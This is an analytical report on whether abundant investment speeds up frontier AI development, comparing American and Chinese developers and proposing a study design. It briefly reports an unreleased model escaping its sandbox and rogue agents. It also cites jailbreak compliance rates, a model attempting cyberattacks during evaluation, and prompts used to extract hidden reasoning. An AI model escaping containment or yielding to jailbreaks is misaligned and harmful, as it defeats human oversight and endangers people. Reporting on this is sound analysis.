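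By September, a freeze would have been less obviously in Anthropic's favour, because it had struggled against OpenAI over the summer. The analyst Holger Mueller had already suggested another selfish motive, that Anthropic might want to slow its competitors to gain time for its own development. Since both a leader and a follower can gain from a slowdown, we can infer little from these motives about whether Anthropic is sincere.

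Selfish motives also don't show that the proposal is bad, because every player in a prisoner's dilemma has a selfish reason to want mutual restraint. Whether the terms treat rivals fairly matters more. Capping every developer's capability at the same level would let followers catch up, while capping everyone's rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage.

### What would count as money buying restraint

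To show that money slows the race, a rich company would have to give up some of its position, for example by holding back a finished model while a rival had a better one on sale. It would have to do this without waiting for others, and let outsiders check. Turning down revenue isn't enough, because it could do that and stay in front.

The closest example so far is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos from the general public. At first, only about 40 organisations could use it, according to Fudan University. A company short of cash would have found it much harder to limit sales of its best model. But Anthropic believed it was ahead when it held Mythos back, and it could still use the model for its own research.

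Secure funding would also have to be the reason for the restraint, and the easiest way to judge that is to compare the same company before and after its finances change. OpenAI may allow this comparison, since it too has filed confidentially to list its shares. If a listing frees it from raising a new round every year, and it then gives its testers months instead of days while Google and Anthropic keep up their pace, secure funding would be part of the reason.

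## Chinese developers: racing with less capital and fewer chips

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI figures summarised in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Yet several Chinese developers release new models every two or three months, and their best models are usually less than a year behind the frontier. If racing required capital on the American scale, Chinese developers would probably have given up or fallen further behind every year.

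### The gap in money and computing

The ratio of 23 to 1 overstates China's disadvantage, partly because it leaves out the state guidance funds. If those funds invested their $184 billion evenly over 2000–2023, they added less than $8 billion a year, and adding that amount to China's 2025 total would lower the ratio to about 14 to 1. If they instead invested all of it in 2019–2023 and kept up that pace through 2025, the ratio would be about 6 to 1.

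The count also leaves out what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, an American think tank. That is about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft initially planned to spend about $160 billion each in 2026, then raised those plans.

China also has far less AI computing power, about 10% of the world's total compared with about 70% for the United States, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. But Chinese firms also rent computing abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that the United States will have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027 if Washington lets them keep renting from American cloud companies, and twelve times as much if it enforces strict controls.

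### Why chips are scarcer than money

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have relied on weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and computing rented overseas. A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimated that China's domestic AI computing came about equally from Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips, though the smuggled share is especially uncertain.

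Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. In an analysis arguing for American dominance in AI, the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia.

The contest model predicts that extra money mostly bids up the price of computing when it is scarce, and prices for restricted chips inside China have risen.

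In November 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres. The rule came close to a test of how chips, apart from money, affect these developers, because it reduced their access to chips without directly reducing their money. That month Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He said that both rented and self-built computing were constrained (钛媒体, 2026, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*). Yet Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reported no plan to cut spending soon. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also delayed its next model, and Alibaba said it would train its next generation on Chinese chips.

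These companies have an obvious reason to blame the US government for delays. Still, Tencent is profitable and wants to train a model faster, but apparently can't buy the chips to do so.

Money is tighter for start-ups. Brookings attributes their shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. The two problems also make each other worse, because a start-up needs more money to buy the same number of restricted chips when their price rises.

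### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also runs. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls began. In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the embargo on advanced chips was. Consistent with this, he took no outside investment for almost three years, while American start-ups with less to show were raising billions.

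High-Flyer's trading profits aren't speculative capital in the sense used here, because Liang didn't have to convince outsiders that DeepSeek would become very valuable. DeepSeek is therefore the best counterexample to the idea that a developer needs speculative capital to race.

DeepSeek's famous training cost of about $5.6 million for its V3 model is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only the final training run, including a small amount of post-training. DeepSeek calculated it in the model's December 2024 technical report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said that it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

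If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (9.6% to 22.6%), the computing for the research behind it cost $25–58 million. That is still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion that year, though OpenAI had many more projects.

DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 3×10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about 1/150 as many as xAI used for Grok 4. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI previewed its first model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek released its own, R1, which it built on V3.

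DeepSeek then published several updates but didn't release V4 until April 2026, 16 months after V3. High-Flyer presumably paid for most of the work on V4, because DeepSeek's first big outside round came that spring. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the round himself, kept control, and repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing AGI.

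Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that by November, Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom had joined DeepSeek's investors. Models DeepSeek releases from now on will be poorer evidence of how a developer races without outside capital.

### Frequent releases behind the frontier

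Four other developers release models on schedules similar to their American rivals'. The table gives prices per million tokens (words or parts of words), first for text a customer sends and then for text the model writes.

| Developer | Main releases | Example of a price |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2 Thinking (November), K2.5 (January 2026), K3 (July), with K2.6 and K2.7 in between | K2.5: $0.60 and $3.00 |
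| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), 4.6 (September), 4.7 (December), 5 (February 2026), 5.2 (June) | GLM-5: $1.00 and $3.20 |
| MiniMax | M1 (June 2025), M2 (October), M2.5 (February 2026) | M2: $0.30 and $1.20 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3-Max (September), Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-Plus: $0.40 and $2.40 |

Moonshot's gaps between releases averaged about 2.4 months, almost the same as OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2026. Tencent released a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average that year, according to 凤凰网. Judged by release cadence alone, Tencent would seem to be racing as hard as OpenAI, even though its model was much weaker.

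Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap seems to have been at the shorter end of that range for much of 2026. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the closed ones on average, and many of the best open models are Chinese.

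Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek's V4 is depend a lot on the test. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated about eight. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81%. On a private test, in which models rewrite programs in a different language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the larger gap is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual task would find.

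Moonshot's K3 made the gap look smaller still. In July 2026 it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of website coding, and it cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But K3 did much worse on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

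The British institute had estimated a gap of only 4–7 months for two other Chinese models on narrower cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark. The gap was wider on long attacks, so Chinese developers seem to be closest on short, well-defined tasks and further behind on work that takes many steps.

### What scarcity changed

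Chinese developers had a strong reason to look for methods that need less computing. For example, in September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model that reduces the computing needed for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each token to the others. In a text of 100,000 tokens, comparing each token with every other takes about 10 billion comparisons. In DeepSeek's model, each token attends to only about 2,000 others, which takes about 200 million full comparisons, plus a first pass that needs little computing to find the relevant tokens.

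Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who says such methods cut the complexity of these calculations by an order of magnitude. Burke thinks Chinese labs found them because they had less computing power, while American labs initially used more chips instead. That is probably part of the explanation, but a developer with plenty of chips would also want to serve ten times as many users with them, and the basic idea of sparser attention predates the export controls by years.

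The link to scarcity is clearer for DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower connections to other chips, and redesigned its software to reduce the resulting delays. Developers with unrestricted chips had much less need to do that.

Rivalry lowers prices, as do lower computing needs. After DeepSeek cut prices sharply in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and the model can't have become that much more efficient in a few weeks.

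Chinese models' price advantage over American ones is also smaller than people often suppose. Osmonbekov reports one firm's estimate that Chinese models can do about 75% of its customers' engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American price. But American developers also sell cheaper models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

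Open weights are harder to attribute to scarcity. Publishing them lets a developer with few chips reach many more users, who can run the model on their own machines, and helps a little-known company get noticed. But Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it had more chips than almost anyone.

### Distillation and the American advisory

A developer can also save computing power through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). This can be ordinary practice, as when DeepSeek improved several small open models with about 800,000 examples produced mainly by its own R1 model. The dispute is about developers who distill a rival's model without permission.

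In February 2026, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models, although the exchanges were split among three companies and many of the answers may have been useless for training.

The NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further on 8 September, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes their advisory's claim that this was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that the companies spread requests over many accounts and resellers,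 and used prompts that got models to reveal reasoning their developers had hidden. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but didn't say it had directed them. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure left out the cost of distilled data.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms.

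The companies may well have distilled on a large scale, and the advisory may well exaggerate how much this helped. Developers can't use distillation to design a more efficient attention mechanism or to get 2,000 slow chips to work together. It probably helps most in post-training, where a model can learn a lot from a modest number of good examples.

The current gap between American and Chinese models may understate how long American developers could pause before Chinese developers caught up, especially if the Americans prevented distillation first. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States, through smuggled chips as well as distillation. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, and half of their progress comes from American sources.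 If American developers paused and those sources ran out, catching up would take about 14 months.

### Independent tests of safety

Outside tests of Chinese models have found weak safeguards. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models it tested. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the joint British and American evaluation. The two institutes published their results a week after Moonshot released K3 and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

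CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win, and that is a reason to read its conclusions carefully. But it ran DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own machines, and anyone with enough chips can repeat the tests.

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its July 2025 safety grades, below every American developer it assessed. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, and Chinese companies publish little about catastrophic risks. Chinese rules require developers to test public chatbots, but mainly for prohibited content. It is unknown how long these companies spend looking for dangerous abilities.

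DeepSeek had a rich owner and no outside investors in 2025, yet it got the same grade as Zhipu, which depended on outside investors. This fits poorly with the theory that investors' demands make developers careless. Perhaps neither company worried much about catastrophic risks while its models trailed the frontier. That would be a poor excuse in 2026, when the gap was sometimes only four months.

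### How good a counterexample China is

Most Chinese start-ups have also depended on speculative capital, but in smaller amounts. Alibaba put about $800 million into Moonshot in 2024. Zhipu spent roughly eight times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2025, which no company can sustain without outside money. It had taken money from funds owned by several Chinese cities, and in January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong and raised about $560 million. MiniMax listed a day later and raised about $620 million. These companies show that a developer can compete after raising hundreds of millions of dollars instead of tens of billions, but they don't show that it can compete without investors.

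Chinese developers also build on research that American money funded. When OpenAI showed that a model could improve by reasoning for longer, other developers all learned that the idea was worth trying, even though OpenAI kept the details secret. Followers can skip many of the failed experiments that use up most of a leader's research computing. The higher share of computing that Z.ai and MiniMax put into their final runs fits this explanation, although two companies are limited evidence.

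If so, a collapse in American funding would eventually slow Chinese developers too. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China's mix of state, private and hedge-fund money would protect it from a crash, and that its cheap models might then win customers worldwide. Chinese funding is probably less exposed, but Chinese developers would have fewer American discoveries to build on, so they might gain market share while improving their models more slowly.

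The Chinese record therefore rules out the strongest version of the accelerant explanation, that developers can't race without American-sized funding rounds. Scarce money and chips kept training runs small, as that explanation predicts, but didn't keep out new developers or steadily widen the gap. CAISI noted in late 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. DeepSeek behaved as the belief explanation predicts, since its founder wanted AGI, had limited means and looked for cheaper methods.

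But no developer has yet led the frontier on a budget as small as those of Chinese developers. The delays of November 2026 also suggest that a severe enough shortage of resources, in China's case chips, slows even a company that badly wants to race. If American start-ups were short of money instead, investors who supplied it would have sped them up.

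## Isolating the effect of financing conditions

A clean test of whether money speeds up the race would cut funding to some developers, for reasons unrelated to AI, and leave funding for others unchanged. Nobody can run that experiment, so economists studying the same problem in other industries look for events that happened to do roughly the same thing. They call the task identification, which means separating the effect of one cause from the effects of other causes that move with it.

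### Why correlation can't settle the question

Funding and release frequency both rose from 2023 to 2026. Several causal paths could produce that pattern:

- **Money → racing.** Investors supply more, so developers train larger models and release them sooner.
- **Progress → money.** A developer releases a strong model, and investors then want its shares.
- **Belief → money and racing.** Founders and investors both become more confident of a huge prize. Founders hurry and investors pay, but the founders would have hurried anyway.
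- **One developer's money → another's racing.** Google speeds up because OpenAI has just raised $40 billion.

Capital causes the speed-up only in the first and last of these.

Funding that comes before a model's release is weak evidence that the funding sped it up. Suppose researchers make a breakthrough in March, investors hear about it and buy shares in June, and the company releases the resulting model in September. The funding came before the release but may have contributed nothing to it.

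A boom in start-ups followed by a crash wouldn't show whether financing had its own effect either. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, review research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, that companies brought to market before a formal venture capital industry existed. Producers rushed in with different versions of each product, and most dropped out once customers had settled on one. Frontier AI could go through the same cycle even if investors were only responding to the technology.

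There are also very few frontier developers. If one of five lost its funding, it would have a one in five chance of slowing down the most even if funding had no effect. And developers keep important outcomes secret, including the size of most of their recent training runs and the time they spend on testing.

Comparing developers that lost funding with those that didn't can understate the effect of the loss, because developers react to each other. Suppose every developer releases a model every two months, and then half of them lose their funding. Those developers now take four months, and their rivals, who feel less pressure, take three. The difference between the groups is one month, although the loss of funding slowed the first group by two months and the second by one.

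### How economists have isolated the effect of money elsewhere

Venture capitalists may back riskier companies in a boom because they have more money, or because a new technology offers riskier opportunities. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tried to separate these explanations. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that raised their first money between 1985 and 2004 and, for each one, counted how many others did so in the same quarter.

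About 35% of start-ups funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) failed, compared with about 20% of those funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th). But among start-ups that later listed on the stock market, those from the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more at listing. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Investor carelessness alone would not explain this pattern, because it should have made the successes worse too.

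To isolate the effect of the money supply, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that leveraged-buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, so venture capital funds tend to raise more when buyout funds do. The part of a venture boom that follows buyout fundraising is therefore probably due to extra money rather than better ideas. The effects were larger when they used only this part. They also found that the same investors changed what they bought in busy quarters, so the pattern didn't come only from newcomers with poor judgement.

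The method fails if buyout fundraising also predicts investors' appetite for risk two years later, which is possible. Still, the result is good evidence that abundant capital changes which companies get started, and it is consistent with neolabs raising billions for research that may fail. It is weaker evidence about the speed of the AI race, because the average first round in the sample was $5.5 million. "Risky" here means likely to lose the investors' money, not likely to cause a catastrophe.

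*Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior* (Fresard, 2010) provides the closest evidence for existing companies. Companies with more cash than their rivals tend to gain customers, but this may be because successful companies accumulate cash. Fresard dealt with this problem in two ways. The first used the share of a company's assets that are physical, such as buildings and machines, which is related to how much cash the company holds but shouldn't directly affect how fast it wins customers. Across 105 product markets, companies whose cash relative to their rivals was one standard deviation higher increased their market share by 2.9% over the next two years.

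Fresard's second method used large cuts in import tariffs, which suddenly exposed American companies to more foreign competition. Companies that had more cash before the cuts did better afterward, and that cash couldn't have resulted from how well they handled the new competition. Fresard also found that cash mattered about twice as much in competitive markets as in concentrated ones, and more when rivals were financially weak.

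This finding is some evidence against the hope that a rich developer will compete less hard. On average, companies with plenty of cash took business from their competitors. But they may have done so by cutting prices or advertising more, neither of which would make AI more dangerous. A 2.9% gain also raises a 20% market share to only 20.6%, so the result doesn't suggest that cash determines who wins.

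A bubble might also change what an invention is worth to the company that makes it. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) define an industry as being in a bubble if its shares have returned at least 100% over two years, have beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years, and have returned more than 50% over five years. Among 49 American industries, they found 74 cases between 1962 and 2017, counting each year of a bubble separately.

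They then looked at how companies' share prices moved in the days after they received a patent, using over a million patents. In a bubble, the market value of a patent was about 30% higher than in ordinary times, and the total value of a company's patents in a year was 40–50% higher. Patents from bubbles didn't bring in any more profit over the next five years than patents from ordinary times.

A company's innovation normally hurts its rivals' sales and share prices. In a bubble, it still hurt their sales, but their share prices hardly reacted. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to investors' disagreement about who will win. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of $100 billion, and each one's shareholders think their own company has an 80% chance of winning. Investors then value the two companies at $160 billion in total. When one of them releases a better model, its shareholders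 become more optimistic, but the other's shareholders still expect to win, so its share price hardly falls.

If AI investors think this way, OpenAI and Anthropic can both raise money on terms that can't both be justified, and neither has to lose investors when the other does well. Funds such as MGX that own shares in several developers fit the theory less well, since they should notice when one holding damages another. The study also found about 15% more patents in bubbles. This correlation is consistent with the accelerant explanation but doesn't prove it, because a real technological advance could raise both share prices and the number of patents.

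Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied the reverse case, a loss of funding. After the dot-com collapse, many venture capital firms had large losses on internet companies. Some had also invested in fields outside information technology, such as medicine, where companies' prospects hadn't changed much. In theory, those companies could have received money their investors had set aside for failed internet companies, or lost funding if their investors could no longer raise a new fund.

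Townsend compared companies whose investors had backed internet start-ups with similar companies whose investors had avoided them, before and after the collapse, and found that the first group had more trouble raising money afterwards, on average. After adjusting for the difference between the groups before the collapse, the estimates imply that a company whose investors had backed only internet start-ups would have raised its next round at roughly half the rate of one whose investors had backed none. To check whether the internet-heavy investors had simply picked worse companies, Townsend looked at companies with several investors and found that the investors with more internet holdings were less likely to put in more money. These investors were all judging the same company, so its quality can't explain the difference.

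This is the best design to copy for AI, since it needs neither a random experiment nor a measure of what founders believe. But the outcome was whether a company raised money again, so a researcher studying racing would also have to find out what the company did afterwards.

### Earlier shocks to AI funding

**High interest rates, 2023–2024.** The US Federal Reserve held its main interest rate at 5.25–5.5% from July 2023 to September 2024 to bring down inflation. Because the cause was unrelated to AI, this period could have provided a test of how AI developers respond to a shortage of capital. But private AI funding rose by about 75% between 2023 and 2024, so developers as a group never experienced one. Investors cut back elsewhere instead, which shows that general credit conditions are a poor guide to how much AI companies can raise.

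The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, most of what the company had raised, before FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million in March 2024 and the rest within months. The forced sale is a poor test of the effect of financing conditions because it didn't change Anthropic's funding. Anthropic had already received FTX's money, and the proceeds of the sale went to FTX's creditors.

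The collapse itself is a better test, because Anthropic suddenly lost its biggest backer to a fraud that had nothing to do with AI. It released Claude four months later, in March 2023. By then Google had invested about $300 million, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September. Losing one rich investor evidently didn't stop a company whose founders wanted to race, but they replaced the investor so quickly that we can't tell what a long shortage of capital would have done.

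**The DeepSeek share fall.** Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 became popular. This shock came from inside AI, and the news that a cheap competitor had almost caught up was itself a reason to race. Within two weeks, Meta had confirmed plans to spend $60–65 billion on capex that year and Alphabet had announced $75 billion. OpenAI brought some releases forward. Money remained easy to get despite the fall in share prices, and OpenAI raised its $40 billion two months later.

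**American limits on investing in China.** Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or that build them for certain military uses. For models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, investors generally only have to report the deal. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3×10²⁴, so its training compute alone wouldn't have triggered the ban.

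Chinese developers didn't choose this rule, but Washington adopted it in response to China's progress in AI. The government had also announced its plans in August 2023, which gave companies 16 months to find other investors, and it tightened controls on chip exports over the same period. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax found money elsewhere and kept releasing models frequently in 2025. A more informative test would compare Chinese start-ups that had relied on American investors with those that hadn't, since the chip controls affected both.

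### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Technology shares fell much further in October and November 2026 than they did after DeepSeek. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. found that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over the two months.

Most of the bad news came from the AI industry itself. On 8 October, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that shares had fallen because OpenAI's annualised revenue was lower than investors had thought, at about $50 billion rather than the widely reported $70 billion. On 30 October, the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, according to Ma (2026) in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*. That could make borrowing more expensive for Meta, but S&P was reacting to Meta's own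 spending, so in this case racing affected finance rather than the reverse. Shares fell again on 4 December because investors feared that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

A few causes were less directly related to AI. Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Nvidia's chief executive also resigned over a personal scandal, which had no obvious connection to the demand for chips. But nobody has separated the effects of these events from those of the other causes. If OpenAI releases fewer models in 2027, disappointing sales could be the reason, whether or not investors are cautious.

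#### What OpenAI and Anthropic could still raise

OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *利空突袭* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 中国基金报. By the end of October it was seeking about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Some investors had cut their commitments, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). The first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

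This is the clearest sign so far of tighter funding at a frontier developer, but it was mild. The lower price was 47% above the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI raised money in March. The $10 billion it gave up would have covered only about three weeks of its planned spending on computing and infrastructure.

OpenAI expected a group from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, to be the largest investor in the round. The deal also gives OpenAI an option to rent new computing capacity in the region. This looks like an example of what the belief explanation predicts, which is that developers will turn to governments when other investors pull back. But MGX had also invested in OpenAI in 2024, when funding was easy to raise.

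Anthropic had no such trouble raising $81.3 billion in its listing. It priced its shares at $83, above the suggested range, and they opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) reported that they closed at $97.17 on a day when the Nasdaq fell by more than 2%. At the closing price, the 980 million shares in the offering would have brought in about $13.9 billion more, so investors were evidently willing to supply more than Anthropic asked for.

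Together the two companies took in about $90 billion in November, up from an average of $36 billion a month in the first half of the year. So the sell-off lowered share prices without creating a general shortage of money for frontier AI companies. It did make investors choosier, but they preferred Anthropic partly because its revenue was growing faster. Any later difference between the two companies could therefore come from their products as easily as from their funding.

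#### What developers did next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, on the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed that month. As of early December, no leading American developer seems to have announced a smaller training run, a delayed release or lower spending because of the sell-off. In China, Tencent and Z.ai expected their next models to take longer, but that followed the new limits on renting chips.

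The one large cut in training came before the sell-off. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI moved some of the resources to safety work. It also cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). A chart of OpenAI's training in 2026 may therefore show a dip just before its shares became harder to sell, which a reader could easily and wrongly attribute to investors.

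In any case, a few weeks is too short to show whether the fall in share prices slowed AI development. Developers trained the models they released in November before most of the fall, on chips they had already paid for or rented. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argues that past investment has already fixed much of the growth in computing power, so a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to affect AI progress. He adds that a share crash needn't reduce investment much, because the big cloud companies have steady revenue, though he finds this less reassuring now that they borrow more.

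The effects should therefore generally appear first in hiring and small experiments, which can change within months. Releases might change by mid-2027, and training runs that depend on new data centres might not change until 2028.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A useful study would have one part on neolabs, because they are numerous, and another on frontier developers, because they matter more.

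The neolab part would use Townsend's method. There are more than 100 neolabs by Leonis Capital's broad count, and most have several investors. Researchers would record each investor's losses since September 2026 on holdings outside AI, such as a Gulf fund's losses from lower oil prices. They would then check whether, among investors in the same neolab, those with larger losses were less likely to put more money into it. If so, they could compare neolabs whose investors had large outside losses with similar neolabs whose investors didn't, and see which trained smaller models, rushed out a product or closed.

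Losses on AI shares would be a less reliable measure, because an investor that owned a lot of Nvidia stock may already have been unusually optimistic about AI, and may have changed its mind about the whole field when the shares fell.

Researchers would rank the frontier developers by how much of their planned spending for the next year had to come from new outside money. They should use figures from September 2026, before anyone could react to the sell-off. OpenAI would rank near the top and Google near the bottom. Anthropic would move down after its listing, so researchers could also compare the company before and after it became financially secure.

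Six developers are too few for much confidence. If two of them depended on new money and both slowed down more than the other four, luck alone would produce that result one time in 15. Including the Chinese developers would bring the total to 12, and if three of those depended on new money, the chance of the same pattern would fall to one in 220. But the Chinese developers lost access to rented chips in November, so researchers should compare them mainly with each other.

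The study would need four kinds of data:

- **Finances.** Cash, committed spending and the date of each payment from investors. Anthropic must now publish much of this every quarter, and OpenAI will have to if it lists in 2027.
- **Training.** The computing used for each large run and for research as a whole. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to document training computation for regulators, who could share it with researchers in confidence.
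- **Testing.** The dates when a model was ready to test, when outside evaluators got access and when the public did. Embedded evaluators such as METR could record these.
- **Capability.** Scores on a fixed set of tests, so that a new version number doesn't count as progress.

Researchers should start the series in January 2025, mark OpenAI's August 2026 pause separately, and follow releases through 2027 and training runs through 2028. They should publish their predictions now, because with so few companies it will be easy to find some pattern afterwards.

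The table gives those predictions for developers that lose access to outside money, compared with developers that don't.

| Outcome | If capital speeds up the race | If belief drives it | If survival pressure makes developers hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Stops growing or shrinks | Keeps growing while other spending falls | No clear prediction |
| Time between major models | Longer | About the same | Shorter, with smaller improvements |
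| Time spent on safety testing | Longer | About the same | Shorter |
| Neolabs | More close or sell themselves | More switch to cheaper methods | More rush out a first product |

The results could easily be mixed. For example, a developer short of money might shrink its largest training run and also shorten testing because it needs a product to sell. That would mean abundant capital had been making models larger and testing longer.

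Researchers should also watch the developers that kept their funding. If Google slows down after OpenAI runs short of money, the slowdown would support the indirect version of the accelerant explanation. This would be weaker evidence than the rest, because Google might slow down for many other reasons and no similar company can serve as a control.
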